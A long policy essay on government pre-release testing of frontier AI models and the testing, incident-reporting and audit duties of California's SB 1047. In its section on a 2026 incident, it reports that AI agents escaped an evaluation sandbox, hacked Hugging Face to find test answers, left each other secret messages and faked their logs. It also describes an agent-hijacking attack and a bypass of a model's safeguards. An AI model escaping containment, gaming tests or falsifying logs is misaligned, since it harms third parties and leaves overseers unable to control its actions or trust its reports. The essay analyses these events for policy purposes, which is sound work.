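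The British hacking tasks were also mostly easy. Only two were at expert level, and none required the skills of government hackers. This gap was tolerable in 2024 because the models were already failing at lower levels. It would be serious in a test of the 2026 models, whose hacking abilities led the government to intervene in their release.

### Testing that changed a product

The testers' work had more visible effects in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, as the US institute was by then called, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and computer systems on a user's behalf. CAISI had access before the July 2025 launch, which helped its team understand how the system's parts worked together. The team then attacked the released product.

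The federal testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but they then found they could get past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

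CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Testing changed the product, but only after release, so it was too late to delay the launch. The public learned of the flaws on 12 September, after the fix. That was the right order, since publishing a security flaw before it was fixed would have helped attackers.

Government testing also changed safeguards before release. The British institute began probing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed product settings and retrained some of its misuse monitors. At Anthropic, CAISI and the British institute tested several early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards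 through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one flaw they found led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

These testers had much better access than those of 2024. Both companies supplied unreleased safeguards, versions of models with protections removed and internal documents about what the safeguards were meant to block. The work continued for months. OpenAI's technical staff met the British team about once a week, and Anthropic was in touch with its government testers daily at critical times. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can achieve more than a single evaluation before a launch.

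Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in presenting the partnerships as a success. Still, the companies admitted to specific and embarrassing flaws, which makes their accounts more credible. A company also has a stronger commercial reason to fix a flaw that lets a stranger take over its customers' accounts than to hold back a model because it is too good at biology, a problem engineers can't correct in a day.

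### More tests and fewer public results

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST said some were of advanced models that companies had still not released. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations it had published. It does not appear to have issued another report on an unreleased American model as detailed as the two from 2024.

Much of what it did publish concerned Chinese models. After an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST described a way of estimating how far a model lags behind others. It combined scores from several benchmarks into a single level of capability by adapting a statistical method for comparing students' test results.

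In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Gizmodo relayed that the pause was to last while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the pause began, since the assessment contains financial data from 17 July. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In November, however, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

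The public has therefore seen more of CAISI's work on models that independent researchers can download and test than of its work on models that only the government and the developer could examine. The case for secrecy weakens once a model is on sale, although some details about weapons or unfixed flaws should stay private.

System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model, could fill part of the gap. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, so readers could not learn from the cards what CAISI had concluded. CAISI may still have found some, since developers decide what goes into a system card and other accounts confirm that CAISI examined these models.

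### Two interventions in the summer of 2026

The government's restrictions on models in June 2026 show how much CAISI's tests counted when officials were willing to act. In the first case, the important finding came from Amazon. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The export-control directive followed on 12 June.

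Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published that assessment itself.

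CAISI seems to have had little influence on the original decision. Transformer reported that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that CAISI's director had been briefed on the model's abilities. The outcome depended more on a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the directive remained secret. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it cited any test results.

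CAISI had a larger part in the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had limited at the White House's request. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to around 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a general release on 9 July.

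Officials and OpenAI's side described this differently. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that companies did not need permission and that the government had not granted any. But a source also told Axios that, before the limited release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach. Most customers waited almost two weeks longer than the first 20 companies. The published accounts do not cover what CAISI found in that time or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it.

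### Expertise, independence and authority

A government tester can bring knowledge that a developer would struggle to hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with o1's hacking tests. They read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. People who know from classified work how real attackers operate can notice an important ability that an ordinary score would not show. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

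Independence from the developer is also valuable because a company that tests its own model has money at stake in the result and may have trained the model on questions similar to those in the test. The British institute reduced the second problem in 2024 by writing 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately. But the testers still depended on the companies, which could decide how early and how fully to give them access to the models.

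By late 2026, some people also doubted CAISI's independence from the White House. ABC News, citing two former officials, reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring it more attention and money. The center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. Its annual allocation of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

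More money would pay for longer and harder tests, but Transformer pointed out that no federal official or developer has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. It can report a flaw and hope for a fix, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. If a company disagreed, CAISI would have to persuade another part of the government to step in.

Developers can choose to give the testers more time. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to support the tests. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say how many days the testers would have or who would decide whether a model qualified.

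## What SB 1047 required before training and before release

The federal testers could examine only what a developer chose to give them, and no developer had to act on their findings. Under SB 1047, the developer would have planned and run the tests, kept the records and decided whether the model was safe enough to release. California would have had no testers of its own, though the Attorney General might later have asked a court to judge the developer's decision. Section 22603 of the bill sets out the developer's duties in roughly the order a developer would have faced them.

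### Security and shutdown

The first duties applied before a developer trained a covered model, when no one could yet measure the model's capabilities. The developer needed reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The California Legislature wanted these protections to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", attackers with great expertise and resources. Security had to come early because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

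The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions under the developer's control. When doing so, the developer had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example at an electricity company that relied on the model.

Critics called the shutdown requirement a kill switch. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that no entrepreneur would want to build a product on a model its developer could turn off at any time (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). But companies that run models on their own servers can already turn them off, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models in June 2026.

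The objection seemed stronger for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) traced some of the confusion to an earlier draft, which limited the duty to copies under the developer's control for modified versions but did not clearly do so for the original model. The final text applies that limit to both. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out the drawback in *Guide to SB 1047*: if a downloadable model proved dangerous, no one could shut down every copy.

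### The safety and security protocol

The largest task before training was to write and adopt a safety and security protocol. It had to cover the risks of the model and its modified versions throughout their life, and to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model or giving outsiders access to it. The California Legislature required the protocol to contain:

- protections and procedures that would, if they worked, satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
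- compliance requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check readily whether the developer had followed them;
- a testing procedure for judging whether the model, or versions derived from it, posed such a risk;
- an account of how the tests dealt with later modifications, such as fine-tuning, new tools or the removal of safeguards;
- an account of how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models or create another covered model in a dangerous way;
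- a detailed description of how the developer would meet its legal obligations and put its safeguards in place;
- the conditions for a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The developer had to name senior staff to make sure employees and contractors followed the protocol. It also had to review the protocol every year in light of the model's abilities and the industry's best practices.

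Before training, the developer had to publish a copy of its safety and security protocol and send one to the Attorney General, so the state and the public would have known that a covered model was coming. The developer could redact these copies only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could demand the full version, which was then exempt from public records requests. After any material change to the protocol, the developer had 30 days to publish an updated copy. It had to keep the full text and a record of revisions for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

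Companies don't always follow their own safety plans. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its voluntary safety policy. In the October 2024 entry, which reviews the policy's first year, the company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Under SB 1047, even a three-day delay might have breached the duty to implement the protocol as written, although the bill reserved its largest fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

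A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised a developer to promise as little as possible. The bill discouraged this by requiring specific commitments and making the protocol's quality relevant in court.

### Assessment, records, safeguards and tracing

The next duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that used a new model to work on its own software would have had to complete these steps even if no customer ever used the model. The exception for evaluation mattered to outside testers. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) had warned that the draft might stop them from testing a model until someone had tested it.

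The developer first had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It then had to record the specific tests and results, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The developer had to keep these records for the same period as the protocol, but the bill did not require it to publish them.

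Test scores mean little without such records, because a small change in the set of tasks can shift a model's score, as the British hacking tests of 2024 showed.

Anthropic had asked for lower expectations of precise, reproducible testing. It argued that a developer could not list every test before a training run that might last months, and that fixing methods early could leave the industry with poor ones. Wiener accepted part of this argument in his August amendments. Calvin, a supporter of the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers now had to record specific tests before release instead of detailing them before training. The protocol still had to identify a general testing procedure at the start.

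The developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the actions of the model and its modified versions, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced to those models. The bill did not specify a method for tracing. A company might have kept logs of how customers used a hosted model, but these would not have covered copies running on other people's machines.

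Traceability would have helped with a common problem in lawsuits over harm. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) noted that if a criminal used AI to steal someone's bank details, the victim might never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

### Who decided whether to release

Section 22603 did not specify which tests a developer had to run or what score was too high. Brookings noted that developers would design the details of their own protocols. The bill also gave no government body access to a model before release and required no licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which supported the bill, presented these features as evidence of its light touch, noting that the bill relied on companies' own assessments of risk.

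The Attorney General would first have learned the outcome of those assessments from a statement that developers could submit up to 30 days after release. California could therefore have sued a developer over a dangerous release, but would usually have had little chance to examine the model beforehand.

Section 22603(c) barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond the permitted purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, and a court would have reviewed the judgment only if the Attorney General sued. The developer also had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year, since a model that was acceptable at release might become riskier as users found new uses for it.

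Unlike most of the other duties, the bar did not mention reasonable care, so it was unclear whether a developer would violate it by releasing a thoroughly tested model with a danger that no one could have expected. On one reading, the developer would violate it because the risk existed, whatever the developer knew. On the other, a risk is "unreasonable" only if a sensible person would have refused to take it given the information available at the time. The second reading fits ordinary legal usage better, but the text doesn't rule out the first.

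### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophic harm. The August amendments changed this to "reasonable care", the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Brookings expected the change to make safety work less rigorous but the law more predictable, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

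The California Legislature listed four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

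All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have followed a good protocol and still lost in court. The comparison with other developers would have let the standard rise without new legislation. For example, if most leading companies adopted a better filter for biology questions, a company without one would have had to explain why. The standard could also have fallen if they all cut back on testing together.

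Ordinary negligence law works similarly. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Kohler and Klaus (2024) concluded in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill mostly clarified a duty developers already had.

That existing duty was uncertain, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models, and could not predict when courts would hold a developer responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model. They compared the question to lawsuits against gun manufacturers over mass shootings, which states have treated very differently. SB 1047 would have made it much clearer in California that developers had to guard against catastrophic misuse by others.

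The bill did not say how much risk was unreasonable. It gave neither an acceptable probability of harm nor a method for working one out, a real gap that the California Chamber of Commerce identified in its *Floor Alert* (2024). The Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not totally eliminate the chance of misuse. It could, because reasonable care has never required the removal of all risk. thezvi explained that the standard balances costs against benefits.

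For example, a developer might estimate that an extra safeguard costing $10 million would cut the chance of a $500 million cyberattack from 3% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 2.5% of $500 million, or $12.5 million, so the safeguard appears worthwhile. If the true reduction is only a tenth as large, the expected saving is $1.25 million and the safeguard no longer appears worthwhile. No one had the data to choose confidently between those estimates. The calculation is even harder when the harm is mass death and the benefits of release go to other people.

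### An example: some help with a biological weapon

In a hypothetical case, a developer preparing to release a model on its own website asks 40 biology graduates to plan how to make a known biological weapon. Half use ordinary internet searches, and the other half also use the model with its safeguards removed. On average, the first group gets 30% of the steps right and the second gets 45%. With the safeguards on, hired testers still get useful answers in 2% of their attempts.

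The developer must first assess whether this model could materially enable a weapon that causes mass casualties. One lawyer might say no, because the groups were small and a partly correct plan is far from a working weapon. Another might say that the model gave beginners help they would normally need from an expert. In their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill's supporters expected that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the model.

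The developer might also rely on the bill's exclusion for public information, but Calvin explained that the exclusion would not protect a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. The information also had to be available from a source other than a covered model, so a competitor's covered model giving the same answers would not have been enough. The federal testers of 2024, by contrast, had judged new models largely by comparing them with those already on the market.

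The developer should also keep records of the tasks, the participants' backgrounds, the scoring rules, the model version and the attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These records would contain dangerous information, so the developer would have to protect them carefully.

The developer must then take reasonable care over its safeguards. An attacker with a 2% success rate can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The developer could retrain the model to refuse more requests, add a filter, or suspend accounts that repeatedly ask about weapons. It should then rerun the tests. If comparable developers already suspend such accounts, failing to do so would count against it.

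Finally, the developer must decide whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. It might release the model to everyone, limit the riskiest functions to approved researchers, or wait. Publishing the weights would be much harder to defend. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading downloadable models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer would therefore have to judge such a release largely by what the model could do without safeguards.

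Anthropic faced a similar decision in June 2026. In its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but judged it to be below the company's threshold for novel ones. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

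SB 1047 treated known and novel weapons alike, since either could cause mass casualties. Under the bill, Anthropic would probably have had to accept that the model could enable critical harm. The legal question would then have been whether the safeguards on the public version (Fable 5) and the limits on access to Mythos 5 were good enough.

### Was the science ready for legal duties?

On 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that it thought the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. One of its main arguments was that nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about their safety protocols or test results. Some developers had no protocol or only a vague one.

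Consumer-protection law already forbids some deceptive claims, and SB 1047's own ban on misleading statements about safety protocols applied only where a statement violated another state law. The bill would have helped more by requiring companies to publish a specific plan and keep their test records, which would have made false claims much easier to prove.

Lofgren thought the bill demanded too much of an immature science. She wrote to Wiener that AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that no standardised evaluations existed that could confidently confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. Legal duties based on such weak methods might not protect anyone. Her letter exaggerated the force of federal guidance, which the bill required developers only to consider. But the amendments did not remove her main objection. On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats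 in Congress, welcomed the new public reporting but still called the available standards and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped".

Anthropic wrote in its July letter that it found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied the policy to a product launch, even though its leaders had spent months drafting it. It concluded that the law should require companies to publish plans and be honest about them, let them decide what the plans contain, and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

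Developers can now gather far better evidence for the assessment that SB 1047 required than they could in 2024, when the US institute left biological weapons out of its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By April 2026, Anthropic was assessing Claude Mythos Preview with expert attackers, automated tests, and trials that measured how much the model helped people with virology protocols and a catastrophic biological scenario.

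Interpreting that evidence still depends heavily on expert judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic based its decision about novel weapons mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic advice, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance when people tested it. Outsiders would find these tests expensive to replicate, and two panels of experts might reach different conclusions.

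Anthropic has also kept changing its thresholds. It revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. The company said the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. That may well be true, but a court could hardly treat a two-week-old threshold as an established standard. In February 2026, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out another dangerous ability, automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

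Lofgren was therefore right that evaluations could not reliably show when a model was too dangerous to release. This is a serious objection to the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because the ban depended on that judgement. It is a much weaker objection to the duties to write a plan, follow it and keep records, which are most useful when methods are changing and outsiders need to see what a company did. Waiting for better science is also risky. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of SB 53 warned that a sudden leap in AI abilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the harm.

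## Compliance statements, incident reports, audits and penalties

SB 1047 would have let each developer decide whether its own model was safe to release. California would have checked these decisions through a yearly signed statement, incident reports and an outside audit, and the Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the rules. The public descriptions of the federal testing agreements mention no equivalent of any of these measures, although six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

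### The statement of compliance

Early drafts of SB 1047 exposed executives to criminal charges. The California Legislature's version of 16 April 2024 required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company had complied with the bill. The certificate went to the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have published summaries of its findings. A developer that claimed an exemption for a model without dangerous abilities had to certify its reasons in the same way.

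Perjury requires a lie, so an officer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. But the certificate had to cover dangerous abilities that the model "may reasonably possess", and experts could disagree about what those were. An executive might well have feared defending that judgement to a prosecutor after a disaster. Wiener dropped both the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division in August.

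The final text replaced the certificate with a statement of compliance, which an officer of the same rank would have signed and sent to the Attorney General. It would have been due within 30 days of the model's first release, or of its first use for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. If a developer began using a new model to write in-house software on 1 March, the statement would have been due by 31 March, even if no customer had access. The developer would then have had to submit a new statement every year while the model stayed in commercial or public use.

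The California Legislature required the statement to contain:

- an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the developer's pre-release assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that the safety and security protocol, even if the developer followed it, would not prevent those harms;
- an account of how the officer had checked compliance, including the materials read, the tests done and the contact details of any outsiders who helped.

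Having to describe the officer's checks would have made it awkward for an executive to sign without reading anything. The assessment of the protocol was more demanding, because the company would have had to put in writing how its own plan might fail. A frank answer would have helped the state but also anyone who later sued the company, so lawyers would probably have pushed for a vague one. The bill exempted the full protocol and audit report from public records requests but not the statement, which gave developers another reason to be guarded.

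The statement's main weakness was that a developer could submit it a month after release. The bill also assigned no specialist staff to read it, since the Frontier Model Division had been removed.

SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, requires a more frequent but narrower report. According to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

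No public account of the federal agreements mentions an executive vouching for a company's compliance. The federal testers received the model itself, which is often better evidence than a signed statement about it.

### Four kinds of incident

A yearly statement is too slow for emergencies, so the bill also required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

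- a model autonomously doing something that no user had asked for;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to the model;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

An event on this list counted as an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The April draft had applied a similar test only to autonomous behaviour, so the theft of a non-exempt model's weights was automatically an incident. Under the final text, a developer could have argued that a particular leak was harmless. That would have been hard to argue about a real theft, but the argument might have succeeded if a trusted contractor had briefly stored the weights in the wrong place.

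The developer had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

In 2024, Anthropic was concerned about such short notice periods. Three days after discovering an incident, engineers may still be trying to stop it, and their first explanation of the cause may be wrong. The sponsors kept the deadline, but the bill did not specify what a report had to contain, so a developer could presumably have sent a brief notice on time and the details later. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recommend a similar arrangement when a full report would interfere with the response.

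Another weakness was that the bill did not specify required contents, so a company could have satisfied it with two sentences and left the Attorney General to ask for the rest. The public might have learned nothing, because the final text omitted the April draft's plan to publish anonymised incident reports.

Employees would have been a second source of information. The bill barred developers from stopping or punishing staff who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules. Staff could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model too small for the bill to cover, even if their employer had broken no law. The bill also required each developer to set up an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who had raised one. These protections would have mattered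 most when a company decided that an event was not an incident and some of its engineers disagreed.

### The Hugging Face incident

An event in the summer of 2026 tests these definitions. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities inside an isolated computing environment, or sandbox, and had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. Working as agents, the models got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to OpenAI's test.

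OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack over about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

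#### Under SB 1047

OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under SB 1047 if the models met the bill's thresholds for computing and cost. The duty applied to unreleased models and had no exception for events during an evaluation. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they acted autonomously, and the failure of the sandbox looks like a critical failure of technical controls. An escape of the weights would have required the weights themselves to leave OpenAI's control, so the agents' reaching the internet was not enough to count as one.

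OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident "demonstrably increases" the risk of a critical harm, since the known damage was far below $500 million and nobody was hurt. It might also have argued that the break-in only revealed a danger already present in the models. The better answer is that the risk did rise while the agents were loose, because skilled hacking agents with no safeguards are more dangerous on the open internet than in a sandbox. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He wrote the bill and has an interest in saying so, but its text supports him.

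The report would have been due by 24 July at the latest, 72 hours after OpenAI's announcement, and perhaps much earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using an internal software service to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and an outage they caused in early July. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. If staff had understood those signs, the 72 hours might have started before the agents reached Hugging Face.

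However, a deadline that starts only when a company learns of an incident gives more time to a developer that monitors its systems poorly or does not check its records. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 1047 partly made up for this weakness by also requiring security measures and audits.

#### Under the laws that followed

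SB 53 was in force at the time but did not require a report, according to the state. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define this term the same way, and that three of its four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The California Assembly's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

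KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. They thought the catastrophic-risk test was the hardest to meet, given the limited harm. They noted in July that outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

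Mission Local reports that the research organisation METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. But METR's report appeared in late August, after an official from the emergency office had told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR's findings were the best evidence, and they existed only because OpenAI had let investigators in.

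New York's RAISE Act did not yet apply. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its definition matches California's, so a similar break-in next year might still not be covered.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in July 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Not yet in effect |
| Main test | Listed event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Actual harm, or deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
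| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Hugging Face incident | Probably reportable | Not reportable, according to the state | Doubtful, even if in force |

SB 53 sets a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies. The California Assembly described amendments that require a developer to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about a critical incident that presents an imminent threat. This deadline would not have applied here if the event was not a critical incident.

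Even a reportable incident may stay out of public view. Reports under SB 53 go to the state, and according to the text published by Counsel Stack, the emergency office must omit trade secrets and sensitive security information from the reports it sends to the Legislature and the governor. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require developers to provide little more than the date and a short summary. Officials would also need to know how strong the sandbox was, how long the attack went unnoticed and whether there had been earlier warnings.

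#### Under a testing agreement

The public terms of the federal agreements would not have required OpenAI to tell CAISI, the federal testing centre, about the incident. NIST's summaries cover access to models, joint research and feedback. The updated memoranda are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they require incident reports. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. Even if those authorities included CAISI, no known rule required the centre to tell California.

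Voluntary disclosure worked better in this case than sceptics in 2024 might have expected. OpenAI published its account five days after Hugging Face's announcement, sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed unauthorised actions by their own agents, none of which SB 53 covered. It also reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a previously undisclosed incident in May involving a German website.

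In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 1047's broader definition of an incident would have served that purpose better, but it would also have led to more reports about events that turned out to be minor.

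### Audits

Incident reports depend on a developer noticing a problem and admitting it. SB 1047 added an outside check by requiring every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year, starting 1 January 2026. The April draft had called for third-party audits only "as appropriate".

The auditor would have examined compliance with all of Section 22603, including cybersecurity, the protocol, testing and incident reports, with access to unredacted materials where necessary. The bill required a report, signed by the lead auditor, that identified any violations, recommended improvements and assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General, who could demand the full version. The bill set no fixed number of days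 for publication.

Two features could have weakened these audits. Developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, who might have hesitated to offend a client. The audit duty would also have begun a year before 1 January 2027, the deadline for GovOps, the state agency in charge of the rules, to issue binding audit requirements consistent with federal guidance. Until those were issued, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, few of which existed.

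The text also contained cross-reference errors. The clause telling auditors to follow GovOps rules cited the subdivision on computing thresholds instead of the one on audits. The penalty clause singled out the paragraph on publishing audit reports, when it apparently meant the neighbouring ban on lying by auditors. A dishonest auditor would probably still have been liable, because the same clause also punished intentional or reckless violations of the other audit provisions.

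Anthropic raised concerns about audits in 2024, and the shortage of experienced auditors was a sound reason for caution. The California Assembly later recognised this problem when it added yearly audits to a draft of SB 53. In its analysis, it called AI auditing a "nascent industry" and delayed the requirement to give the industry time to grow. The final law has no audit mandate. Illinois was the first state to enact one, and its annual independent audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

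The sponsors had kept the audits in SB 1047, and supporters now think the delay in starting them was harmful. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits if the bill had become law. An early start would have meant some poor audits in 2026, but it would also have given auditors two years of practice before Illinois's requirement takes effect.

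The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that a company can limit what a voluntary review covers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the two groups agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Those questions would have been central to an audit under SB 1047, and a developer could not have excluded them by agreement. However, a yearly audit might have reached them only many months later, whereas METR and Redwood published within weeks.

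#### The White House accord

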